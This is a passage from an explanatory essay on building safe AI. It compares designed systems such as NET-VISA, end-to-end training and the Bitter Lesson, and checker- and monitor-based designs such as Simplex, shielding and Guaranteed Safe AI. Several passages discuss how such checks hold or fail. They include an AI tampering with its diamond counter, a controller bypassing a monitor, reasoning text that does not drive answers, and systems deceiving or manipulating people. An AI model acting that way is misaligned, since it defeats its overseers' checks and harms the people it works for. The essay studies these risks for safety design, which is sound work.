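where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with time until it exceeds every possible reward. Melo and colleagues say this guarantees that the system eventually halts. That holds only if the system really maximises U and can stop the cost by halting, and whether a trained system pursues the goal its builders specified is the very question they set out to answer. The counter doesn't need that assumption.

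A system can also do harm before it halts. Melo and colleagues say that halting makes a system's alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned. This is a more modest claim than their title suggests.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that even this is too optimistic. Checking one finite system is possible in principle but can take too long to be practical. No algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds across all finite configurations, or whether a self-modifying system will keep a safety property after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can receive lasting certification.

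The conclusion doesn't follow, because these results, like Rice's theorem, rule out a general test but don't rule out proofs about particular designs. For example, a navigation program could replace its map every night but send every speed command through the same limiter, which has been proved to work. Its behaviour would change daily, yet it would never command a speed above the limit. A system can keep learning without losing a guarantee if its builders confine the changes to parts that can change without invalidating the proof.

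### Problems that more computing power would not solve

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, worked on the theory needed for such designs. In 2015 Nate Soares, then its director, explained that he thought it dangerous to build a very powerful AI system without understanding why it works, because a powerful search can succeed in ways that nobody expected. For example, in 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit to produce a steady oscillation. One circuit it found used its own tracks as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests in a simulation without radio waves would not have revealed this.

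MIRI chose research problems by asking what people would still be unable to do if the task were much easier. Soares gives the example of programming a computer the size of Jupiter, with robotic factories, to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew how to write that program, even with so much computing power available.

This is surprising, because brute force does work in principle for tasks that supply a score. A brute-force program treats every possible program, up to some size, as a guess about how the score arises. Without needing to examine how any guess works internally, it discards those that contradict its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and chooses the actions that the weighted guesses predict will score highest.

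The real world doesn't provide a diamond score, so the program would have to look inside its world model, find the carbon atoms and count the bonds between them. It would have to keep doing this correctly after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. If its builders attached a diamond counter and told it to maximise the reading, the best plan might be to tamper with the counter. Soares's example gives another reason to want a readable world model. The system itself may need one to pursue a goal about the world rather than its own sensors.

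Soares compares this work with Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on how a computer could play perfect chess given unlimited time. Practical programs took decades longer and never searched the whole game, but they used the concepts of game trees and backtracking search. The comparison is encouraging but selective, since solutions that assume unlimited computing power don't always lead to practical ones. Soares also concedes that engineers made a lot of progress with neural networks before anyone had a good theory of them.

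MIRI's work has produced mathematics rather than a design for an AI system. In 2016, for example, its researchers published a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. In 2020, MIRI reported that its main research effort of the preceding years had made too little progress, and by 2024 it had turned mainly to policy and public communication.

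### Well-founded AI and the detection of nuclear tests

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the term *well-founded AI* for systems built from components that have exact meanings and rest on established theory. One of his main examples is *probabilistic programming*. A probabilistic program describes how observations come about, including the random steps, and an inference algorithm uses that description to work out the likely causes of actual observations.

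Russell helped build a system on this principle that is now in daily use. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) describes software for the organisation that monitors compliance with the treaty banning nuclear tests. About 120 seismic stations worldwide send lists of *arrivals*, moments when the ground seemed to shake. Each arrival comes with a time, a direction, a strength, a measure of how steeply the wave came up, and a guess at the type of wave. Up to 90% of the arrivals are false. The system has to turn these lists into a *bulletin*, which gives the time, place, depth and magnitude of each event. Most of the events are earthquakes. Human analysts then review the bulletin.

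NET-VISA's model has two halves. One gives the probability of any set of events X before anyone looks at the data, and the other gives the probability of the arrivals Y if those events took place. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(X | Y) ∝ P(X) × P(Y | X)

The first half contains what seismologists know about earthquakes. Events occur at random times, about 4.6 an hour, and each one-unit increase in magnitude makes them ten times rarer. They tend to happen where earlier ones did, but 0.1% of the probability is spread evenly over the Earth because a nuclear test could take place anywhere.

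The second half describes how signals travel and how stations detect them. For each of 14 types of wave, a formula gives the chance that a particular station will detect it, given the event's magnitude, depth and distance from the station. A standard table predicts when the wave will arrive, and a bell-like curve with a sharp peak describes the usual errors in that prediction. Other parts cover false arrivals and echoes of earlier arrivals. People chose all these formulas, but the software estimated many of the numbers in them from about ten weeks of past data.

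The system scores each possible event by comparing the probability of the data if the event happened with their probability if the arrivals assigned to it were only noise or echoes. Suppose a station had a 95% chance of detecting the event and recorded an arrival that fits the event 200 times better than it fits noise. That multiplies the score by 0.95 × 200 = 190. If a second station, also with a 95% chance, recorded nothing, that multiplies the score by 0.05, for a combined factor of 9.5. Classical methods typically ignored stations that detected nothing.

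There are too many possible bulletins to compare them all, so NET-VISA improves one step by step:

- It proposes events by assuming that an arrival is a common type of wave from the surface, and calculating where such a wave would have started.
- It reassigns each arrival to the event and wave type that explain it best.
- It tries 100 random small changes to each event's time, place, depth and magnitude, and keeps the best.
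- It deletes events that are less probable than the alternative explanation of their arrivals.

Unlike the Kalman filter, this search has no proof that it finds the best answer. A system can have understandable parts and still use an inference method whose performance is known only from measurement.

Arora and colleagues compared NET-VISA with the system already in use, Global Association, on seven days of data kept out of training. Analysts identified 832 events in that week. The table gives the percentage of these events each system found.

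| Events | Number | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 832 | 69.7% | 88.5% |
| Magnitude 2–3 | 36 | 50.0% | 88.9% |
| Magnitude 3–4 | 558 | 66.5% | 88.0% |
| Magnitude above 4 | 164 | 86.6% | 92.1% |
| Detecting stations all on one side | 244 | 48.8% | 77.0% |
| Depth of 500–600 km | 12 | 58.3% | 41.7% |

The number of missed events fell by roughly 60%, from about 252 to 96, with no increase in false events. The improvement was largest where data were scarce, which is where knowledge built into a model should help most. NET-VISA did worse on the few very deep events, perhaps because it treated all depths down to 700 km as equally likely. It had a small advantage over Global Association because it could use some stations to propose events, while Global Association could use those stations only to confirm events.

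The analysts' list was incomplete. A regional bulletin for the continental United States, based on many more stations, contained 132 events that week. The analysts found 3.0% of them and NET-VISA found 14.4%.

NET-VISA's structure lets its operators measure the effect of a particular assumption. For instance, they wondered whether it would miss an explosion in a place without earthquakes. In a rerun of 2013 data, North Korea's nuclear test received a total score of 821.5 on a logarithmic scale, and the location term had lowered it by only 12.7. A large trained network might have no single term that shows the effect of such an assumption.

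Since January 2018, analysts have used NET-VISA to find further events after reviewing the list from the older system, Global Association. In the year from July 2018, NET-VISA found about 86% of the events in the final reviewed bulletin, compared with 70% for Global Association. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, 2025) describes a version that handles events in rock, air and water.

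This is good evidence that a designed model can beat hand-tuned rules in a demanding real task. The comparison didn't include a trained network, so it provides no evidence about end-to-end learning. Much of the model also came from seismology, including tables of how long waves take to travel through the Earth, and nothing so precise exists for everyday objects or conversation. But the approach doesn't require people to list every object in advance. Arora's thesis, *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, classes NET-VISA as an *open-universe* model, which has to work out how many things exist as well as what they are like.

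### Writing the algorithms of intelligence directly

In *Goal*, Johannes Mayer proposes designing general intelligence by finding the algorithms that build world models, make predictions and plans, and combine existing knowledge. *Goal* describes work on how a system could discover useful actions, such as grabbing an object, from the way one situation changes into another, and useful concepts, such as a tree, from patterns within a situation. Mayer would use the finished system for one narrow but very important task, such as making a working digital copy of a human mind. *Goal* is a research plan and does not include any of the algorithms it proposes to find.

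In the discussion of the plan, one commenter agreed with its basic logic but warned that it is easy to study the wrong part of the problem. For example, someone could say that a person gets a sofa through a doorway by using one faculty to recognise the sofa, another to work out how to rotate it, and a third to move the arms. That wouldn't explain where the concept of a sofa came from, or why the person cares about not scratching it. Mayer agreed, and said his main question was how a mind can build a world model.

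Mayer expects that understanding the algorithms would give designers new ways to control the system, even if the world model those algorithms built were too large to read. Designers could limit how many steps ahead the system plans, or allow it only the concepts its task requires, so that it couldn't think about manipulating people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also joined the discussion, doubts that either method would work. Nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan needs, and it might need fewer than the intended plan. An algorithm that can learn about cars by watching a street will learn about people in the same way. A system told to design a better solar cell might also find manipulating people useful, because it could bring in money for more experiments.

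These replies show that Mayer hasn't yet found a reliable control, but they don't show that none exists. Mayer answers that a limit on search depth is still easier to reason about than a limit on the computing power of a black box. That is reasonable, but people can still set a limit in the wrong place even when they understand it.

### Whether success would make AI more dangerous

Byrnes's larger objection is that Mayer's project could be harmful if it succeeded. He expects directly designed algorithms for general intelligence to need far less computing power than today's methods, probably by orders of magnitude, and thinks one consumer graphics card could be enough. Many people and groups could then run such a system, making it much harder to govern. The algorithms would probably also learn from less data, which could mean a rapid jump in ability and little time to study weaker versions.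 Large language models, by comparison, arguably have some safety advantages because they rely on human knowledge and concepts and often reason in words.

Byrnes also distinguishes between helping alignment research and making a good outcome more likely. Researchers could learn a great deal from the source code of a misaligned superintelligence, but publishing it would be a catastrophe. He therefore recommends working on alignment first. Researchers can do this without inventing anything that makes AI more capable, by assuming that a future system will store its knowledge in some familiar form, such as a network of probabilities, and asking how to give it safe goals.

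Mayer agrees that cheap general AI would be dangerous in many hands, and his first answer is that anyone who finds the algorithm before knowing how to control it should keep the code private and ideally not even run it. Secrecy would help prevent a leak, but it wouldn't stop someone else from making the same discovery. A short, efficient algorithm is also harder to contain than a system that needs an enormous data centre, because knowing the idea may be enough to rebuild it. Secrecy also weakens the argument from trust, since outsiders can't check a design they aren't allowed to see.

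Limiting the system to a single task is meant to reduce the danger further. A narrow goal is probably easier to specify than everything people value. But copying a human mind is a hard scientific problem, and a system able to solve it might also be able to acquire resources or deceive people along the way. Its builders would still need a reliable way to keep it to the task.

Mayer also doubts that there is time to finish alignment first. He accepts that this might be safer if everyone could coordinate, but says others are building powerful AI anyway. He adds that understanding intelligence and understanding how to align it are largely the same work. Another participant in the discussion suggests that a complete theory of alignment would be easy to turn into a recipe for general AI. If so, finishing alignment first, as Byrnes prefers, carries some of the same risk. Mayer thinks work on alignment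 and work on intelligence could be partly separated. For example, a theoretical solution for building an AI that lets people switch it off would reveal little about how to make an AI intelligent.

The objection applies to designs for general intelligence and hardly at all to narrow systems. An efficient program for locating earthquakes doesn't give anyone the means to build a general planner. Flint's proposal falls in between, because software that could design and explain any artifact might also be able to design more capable AI.

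## The case for training the whole system end to end

A designer who divides a task into parts has to know what the parts should be. For the ship, a theorem shows that the controller needs only the estimate of position. Nobody has a comparable theorem for understanding speech or driving through a town, so people choose the parts by judgement. Advocates of end-to-end training expect a learning algorithm to find better arrangements than people do, and its advantage to grow as computing power gets cheaper.

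### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known version of this argument is historical and comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) cites four cases of a pattern he sees across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from a method that uses much more computation and much less knowledge of the subject.

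| Field | Knowledge that researchers built in | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game's structure | Massive search, which beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge and special features of the game, used to avoid search | Search combined with learning from self-play, about 20 years later |
| Speech recognition | Words, the basic sounds of speech and the shape of the vocal tract | Statistical models from the 1970s, then deep learning |
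| Vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed features | Deep networks with only a few built-in regularities |

Sutton's explanation is that the available computing power seems roughly fixed over the length of one research project, so adding knowledge looks like the only way to improve. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake the others. Adding knowledge and using more computation need not conflict in principle, but time spent on one is taken from the other, and hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale up.

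Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep improving as computation grows. He wants people to build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", and to let the system discover the complexity. His argument also supports systems that aren't neural networks, such as the chess program of 1997, which relied on search and used little learning. Even Mayer's plan fits the essay fairly well, since Mayer wants people to write the algorithms that build a world model but not the model's contents. Sutton objects to writing those contents by hand, for example as simple theories of space, objects or symmetry. He would expect a more general system to overtake one like NET-VISA, which uses formulas from seismology.

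But "eventually" sets no deadline, so if a designed system leads its field today, a defender of the lesson can always reply that its replacement is still to come. Sutton also chose the cases himself. Wikipedia's article *Bitter lesson* mentions two broader checks. A review of 20 years of papers from a computer vision conference found strong adherence to the lesson's principles. A comparison of reinforcement learning methods found that general techniques for stabilising training did much better than improvements specific to reinforcement learning. All this evidence is about performance. Even if the lesson is right about which systems will be most capable, that is no reason to think anyone can guarantee what they will do.

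### Whether language models follow the lesson

In *Game over for pure LLMs*, Marcus observes that supporters of ever-larger language models often cite the essay, though he considers its thesis overstated. Sutton himself doubts their reading. In *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and lost. In a later podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he called them both a positive and a negative example, because they improved enormously by absorbing the internet, but the internet is finite and the world is much bigger. He added that researchers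 do need sophisticated algorithms, provided the algorithms scale with computation.

Patel asked why a model trained on human text couldn't be the starting point for learning from experience, given that such models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is more like planning with known rules, whereas in the physical world a system has to learn the consequences of its actions. He also said that researchers who start from human knowledge have always ended up locked into it. He was extrapolating from earlier cases, and language models have continued to improve since. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, objects that discarding everything people and evolution have already learned would require an enormous amount of computation.

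The comparison with games may mislead. A Go program can generate as many training games as it needs, but people have to write the text that a language model learns from. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, an ICLR blog post, concludes that scaling has made researchers more dependent on hand-made knowledge while giving them less control over it. Beren Millidge, quoted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, says developers spend billions of dollars on experts who write questions, answers and examples of reasoning. He compares this to the era of expert systems, when developers wrote specialists' knowledge into programs as explicit rules.

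In end-to-end training, experts supply examples instead of rules. A doctor can give a good diagnosis without being able to state the rule behind it, so examples can carry knowledge that no designer could write down. But an engineer can read and check a rule, while nobody can easily tell what a network has learned from a million examples or which unusual cases those examples missed.

### What gets lost between components

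The Bitter Lesson is about the knowledge people build into a system. Another argument for end-to-end training is about the information designers leave out when they decide what one component can pass to the next.

Suppose the detector in a driverless car estimates a 40% chance that a pedestrian is in the road. If hitting a pedestrian has a loss of 100 and braking has a loss of 1, driving on has an expected loss of 0.4 × 100 = 40, so the car should brake. But if the detector can send the planner only "pedestrian" or "none", and sends "pedestrian" only when the chance is above 50%, the planner receives "none" and drives on. Both components meet their specifications, yet the expected loss is 40 times what it would have been with braking.

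A network trained end to end has no such gate in the middle. Each hit in training produces an error signal that travels back through the network and adjusts every weight that contributed, including those that help detect pedestrians. The early layers can pass thousands of numbers to the later ones, and training determines what those numbers represent.

A designer can reply that this was simply a bad interface, since decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, already shows what the detector should send. If p is the probability of a pedestrian, the car should brake whenever 100p is greater than the loss from braking. With these losses, the threshold should be 1%, not 50%. Because the loss from braking varies, the detector should send p itself. If a lorry is close behind and the loss from braking is 20, the right threshold is 20%. A detector with its threshold fixed at 1% would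 then make the car brake when p is 5%, for a loss of 20, although driving on has an expected loss of only 5.

This reply works for the example if the detector's probabilities are accurate. It is harder to foresee all the information that later decisions will depend on. The number p doesn't show which way the pedestrian is walking, or whether the doubtful shape in this video frame is the same one as in the last. A designer can add a field for each of these, and another whenever something else turns out to matter. A complete probability distribution over everything in the scene would always be enough, but it is far too large to calculate or send, so somebody has to choose a summary.

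In speech recognition, for example, older systems reduced the sound to a hand-designed set of measurements, then to *phonemes*, the basic sounds of a language, and then to words. 1Cademy's *Large End-to-End Neural Networks Can Avoid Representation Limits*, a course note, explains that a network trained directly from sound to text avoids the limits of those summaries and, if the network is large enough and has enough data, may approach the lowest possible error rate. Another set of course notes, *Whether to use end-to-end deep learning*, lists the need for large amounts of labelled data and the loss of potentially useful hand-designed components as main disadvantages.

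Removing the interface also removes something engineers could test. If the designers keep a detector and a planner but train them together, the car may drive better, but nothing keeps the detector's output equal to the probability that a pedestrian is present. Glasmachers (2017) notes in *Limits of End-to-End Learning* that a module in such a system may not learn the role its designer intended, and that it is difficult to find out whether it has.

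### How much data the whole task needs

Theorists have studied how many examples decomposition saves. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), who both worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, begin *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* with the number of examples needed to test a finished system. As with the sorter tested on a million lists, showing that failures are rarer than ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples, which is impractical when ε has to be tiny.

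They then consider an accident that happens only when several things go wrong together. For instance, the camera misses a vehicle, the radar also misses it, and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. If the events were independent, their probabilities would simply multiply. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow some dependence by assuming that earlier events raise the probability of the next by at most a factor c. For T events with probabilities p₁ to p_T,

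P(accident) ≤ cᵀ × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

If three events each have a probability of one in a million and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By their formula, about 16 million examples with none of the three events would support this bound with 95% confidence. Direct testing would need about 10¹⁸ examples.

Almost all of the reduction in required data comes from the assumption about c. Suppose that in one moment out of every ten million, heavy snow hides a vehicle directly ahead from both sensors. Each event could still have a probability below one in a million, but all three would occur together about 75 billion times as often as the bound allows. The method was supposed to remove the need to observe rare joint failures, but checking the assumption would require observing them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua sensibly justify part of the assumption by arguing that a car in a dangerous position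 is close and therefore easier to detect, but that reasoning doesn't extend to two sensors in the same snowstorm.

Their bound for the whole car also includes a term for accidents that happen when every component works properly. They assume this term is close to zero and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of such an accident. The term would also cover the car that ignored a 40% chance of a pedestrian. Systems trained end to end could make the same saving as designed ones. Two such networks, each able to apply the brakes, would have an equally small joint failure rate if their failures were nearly independent.

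In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) study how many examples a learner needs. They model a task as a chain of T steps, all produced by the same unknown rule, much as a language model writes out its reasoning one word at a time. The learner has to predict the final answer. In end-to-end training it sees only questions and final answers, while in the alternative it also sees every intermediate step.

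The results depend on how varied the possible rules are. A standard measure is the *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs for which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Joshi and colleagues prove that end-to-end training needs at most roughly d × T examples, and that some families of rules require about that many. For one family with d = 10 and T = 1,000, any learner given fewer than 5,000 examples has, for some rule in the family, at least an 80% chance of getting at least a quarter of the answers wrong. When the learner sees the steps, the number of examples needed grows at most with the logarithm of T. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) later proved in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that it need not grow with T at all.

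There are several reasons not to read this as a general verdict against end-to-end training:

- Hanneke and colleagues show that the number of examples it needs can grow at almost any rate between not at all and in proportion to T, depending on the family of rules.
- If the number of possible rules is finite, as it is for a network whose weights have a fixed number of digits, Joshi and colleagues give a bound that doesn't depend on T. Each rule produces only one mapping from questions to final answers, however many steps it takes. For a network with billions of weights, though, the bound runs to billions of examples.
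- *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) considers a learner that meets examples one at a time. If the worst-case number of mistakes in learning a single step is finite, the number for the whole chain grows only with the logarithm of its length.
- The whole can even be easier to learn than its parts. Hanneke and colleagues construct families whose final answer takes no examples to learn when the number of steps is even, but is impossible to learn when the number is odd, even with every step shown. A single step is then unlearnable although two steps together are trivial.

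A learner with enough examples may still be unable to find the rule in a reasonable time. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) describes a result by Joshi and colleagues that, under standard assumptions, learning chains of simple linear rules from final answers alone requires an infeasible amount of computation, even when learning to predict each next step is easy.

Glasmachers observed this difficulty in practice in small networks. A single module easily learned to copy one of ten symbols through a narrow layer. When he stacked modules and trained them together, each extra one multiplied the training effort by about ten, because a module gets a useful error signal only when the others already work reasonably well. With five modules, eight of ten runs failed to learn the task within a billion training steps. He then placed the same copying modules on top of a network that recognised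 handwritten digits with about 99.3% accuracy. With two extra modules, only three of ten runs learned to recognise all the digits, and with four, learning failed entirely.

In another experiment, an agent had to learn how a small grid world worked while also learning to plan five moves in it. It succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the others it settled on turning in place, which avoided penalties but never reached the goal. The world model and the planner each learned easily when the other was already correct, so training the world model first on random moves solved the problem.

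Glasmachers called the examples "somewhat contrived" and left open whether real tasks would run into the same limits. Mostly, they haven't. Engineers now train very deep networks end to end, helped by shortcut connections that carry signals past each layer, a feature his stacked modules lacked. The theory gives better support to a compromise in which people don't write the components but still have to know the correct intermediate steps and show them to the learner. Language models learn this way when they are trained on worked solutions, which is partly why developers pay experts to write those solutions.

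### Safety arguments for learned systems

Most of the argument so far has been about ability and cost. Some people also think learned systems, especially language models, could be safer than designed ones.

One reason to train a system end to end is that it can learn human concepts that nobody can specify. No one has an exact definition of the difference between advising a person and manipulating them, but human writing contains countless examples of both. A network trained on that writing can learn to distinguish them in situations that no rule-writer anticipated. This could narrow the specification gap for the tasks where it is widest. But a system that can recognise manipulation may still manipulate people, as confidence tricksters do. Developers still need training that makes the system act on the right concept, and good evidence that it will continue to do so after a distribution shift.

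Language models also do part of their reasoning in readable text. A person or another program can check the steps for a bad plan before the system acts, which isn't possible with a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. But the written steps may not determine the answer. In the end-to-end setting that Joshi and colleagues study, training checks only the final answer, so it doesn't directly reward earlier steps for being accurate or even relevant. Training on the steps themselves makes them look like the examples, but doesn't prove that the answer depends on them.

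Developers can also correct a learned system by training it further. If a chatbot gives harmful advice, they can add examples of better answers without finding the faulty line of code, and the correction may carry over to similar cases. But somebody first has to notice the fault. Because many behaviours share the same weights, a change meant for one can affect others, and no contracts between parts show which tests to repeat. The continual learning that Sutton wants would let a system adjust while in use, but it would also make earlier test results out of date. The ICLR post raises the related worry that a company could leave its chatbot to learn from customers, who would then suffer from its mistakes.

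A more basic argument is that there may be no better alternative. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 post by 1a3orn, argues that general intelligence probably requires huge numbers of simple, similar, connected units. Animal brains have this form, and decades of work on other kinds of program produced nothing as general as neural networks. Among systems of this kind, the large tables of weights in today's networks may be the easiest to study. They are digital files that anyone can copy, and the networks' calculations run in a fixed order. In a brain, or in hardware modelled on one, units fire at irregular times, and measuring the strength of even one connection can take a great deal of work.

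1a3orn adds that language models are hard to understand mainly because of their subject matter. Human writing covers nearly everything, so any system that predicted it equally well would contain something just as complicated. On this view, a designer who insists on readable parts wants an option that probably doesn't exist.

1a3orn accepts that the record of failed alternatives isn't proof. Few people have recently put comparable effort into them, and even the most understandable known form of powerful AI could be too hard to understand in time. The claim about subject matter is also too strong as a general rule. Sorting is a simple task, but Gatmiry and colleagues' tiny sorting networks were hard to interpret, partly because of how they stored their method. Even if powerful AI has to consist of large matrices, engineers could still divide them into separate networks with narrow channels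 between them. The argument therefore supports using learned parts more strongly than it supports training them all together.

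## The case for proofs around learned parts

If powerful AI needs learned parts that nobody can read, engineers can still try to prove something about the system that contains them. The certificate checker for sorted lists made such a proof possible for any sorter. Supporters of this third approach accept black boxes if someone has proved the properties that matter for the whole system, or if a sound checker tests each output before it is used.

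### Proposer and checker

In the simplest version, an untrusted *proposer*, which can be as large and opaque as its builders like, searches for an answer, and a trusted *checker* tests whether the answer meets the specification. This is useful when checking is much easier than finding. If a proof has 100 steps, with ten plausible choices at each step, a blind search faces 10¹⁰⁰ possible proofs, but checking a finished one takes only 100 small tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that a proof checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of handwritten code.

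A recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found with the company's model, Claude, and released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that every zero has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose proof checker is called the *kernel*. Nobody could read that much, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day.

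Readers of this proof have to trust its statement, but not Claude. The statement takes two lines in Lean and means that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. (The zeta function has no natural value at 1, but Lean requires one, so the statement excludes that point.) The statement is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody wrote it to suit the proof.

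The two lines depend on other definitions, such as the definition of the zeta function, which experts also had to vet. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) lists 51,692 declarations in a file that contains only the statements of the hypothesis and four related theorems, with the library material they need, compared with 1,468,418 in the full proof. Even in the smaller file, people have to judge only the definitions, because the kernel checks the theorems.

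A false proof could still have got through in several ways. It might have proved something else under the same name, so two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version. It might have relied on an extra assumption, but Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms. Code hidden in the files might have tampered with the checking software, so the final checks used an export of the proof that contained only data. The kernel might have had a bug, as Lean has had in the past. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages and are unlikely to share a bug. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

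According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, Alpöge worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks. Con-leche checked the result in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Slightly older versions of con-leche and con-ron didn't support one type of definition in the proof, so they gave no verdict, as a sound checker should when it can't check a proof.

The check establishes that the theorem is true, but not why. ENTER.CO quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that no human understands the proof yet. Flint wanted useful artifacts to come with an accurate explanation, and this proof came without one. Someone who only wants to use the theorem doesn't need that explanation, but a mathematician who hopes to learn new methods from the proof still has a lot of work to do.

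### Checking actions before they happen

Someone can check a proof before using it, but a controller has to act many times a second, and some of its mistakes are permanent. Control engineers therefore use *run-time assurance*, which checks a system's behaviour while it operates. The best-known design is *Simplex*, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. It pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple, verified backup. A monitor lets the complex controller act as long as the backup could still bring the system back to safety.

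Suppose a learned program is driving a car towards a stationary obstacle. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, and a the rate at which the brakes can reliably slow the car. The car needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a = 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. A car that is 10 metres from the obstacle at this speed hasn't crashed yet, but nothing can now prevent it. The monitor therefore has to keep the car within the states from which braking still works:

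S = {(d, v) : d ≥ v²/(2a)}

In general, a *safe set* is a set of acceptable states that the system never leaves if the backup takes over inside it. The switching rule is then:

- If every state that could follow from the learned controller's proposed action, up to the next decision, lies in S, carry out the action.
- Otherwise, let the backup act.

Suppose the car makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared. In that time, full acceleration would move it forward 2.0 metres and raise its speed to 20.3 metres per second. It would then need 41.2 metres to stop, so the monitor allows full acceleration only if the obstacle is at least 43.2 metres away.

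The proof that the car never hits the obstacle uses an invariant, like the proof for bubblesort. The car starts in S. The monitor allows the learned program's action only if the car will still be in S afterward. If the backup applies the brakes instead, the distance to the obstacle and the distance needed to stop shrink by the same amount, so the car again stays in S. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned program works, so it holds even if that program is badly trained or hostile, as long as the program can't bypass the monitor or interfere with the brakes.

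This guarantee reduces performance. If the designers allow for wet roads by assuming that the brakes slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared, the limit rises from 43.2 to 70.7 metres. On a dry road, the monitor will then interrupt a good driver 27.5 metres too early. Some systems have no strict safe set. The ship in the earlier example faced Gaussian pushes, which have no maximum size, so no controller could guarantee that it would stay within 10 units of its line. A designer would have to assume a largest possible wave or accept a probability bound.

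*Shielding* applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. A shield removes unsafe actions from the list of options and lets the learned program choose among the rest. Dalrymple (2024) notes in *Safeguarded AI* that a shield can also make training more efficient, because the program doesn't explore actions that the verifier would reject. The program may then come to depend on the shield, since it has never learned what happens without one. Dalrymple also argues that checking at run time is more practical, because proving a network safe in every possible situation can take an exponential amount of computation, while a monitor has to check only the current situation.

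The US Air Force has used a system of this kind on its F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot as the unverified controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It takes control at the last moment when the manoeuvre would still work, then hands control back. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and the aircraft dived towards the ground until the system pulled it up. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. This record is measured performance, not a proof, but it shows that taking over late and rarely can work in service. The designers put staying out of the pilot's way ahead of preventing every collision, since pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting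 them.

A monitor also needs accurate information, which in many systems comes from a learned part. Harel, Marron and colleagues (2019), in *Labor Division with Movable Walls*, propose building systems from components that can each request or block events. A written rule might block a vehicle from moving forward while the traffic light is red, whatever the other components request. But if a neural network recognises the colour of the light, the rule is only as reliable as the network. Harel and colleagues suggest giving learned parts smaller jobs over time. A robot might at first rely on a network to avoid all obstacles. Later, written rules could handle walls and fences. The network would then only have to recognise unusual things such as a wet-floor sign, and another rule would work out which area to avoid.

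### Guaranteed Safe AI

Avoiding one obstacle involves very little of the world, but *Guaranteed Safe AI* extends the idea to AI systems in general. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Stuart Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, defined the approach in 2024. They argue that testing isn't enough for systems that could do great harm. For instance, ChatGPT's developers had spent months evaluating the model behind it, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

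The framework has three components: a world model, a *safety specification* that defines which effects on the world are acceptable, and a *verifier* that produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model. In the car example, the world model contains the equations of motion and the limits on braking and acceleration. The specification requires the car not to hit the obstacle, and the verifier establishes the argument about S.

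By Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, a system is guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative safety guarantee that meets three conditions:

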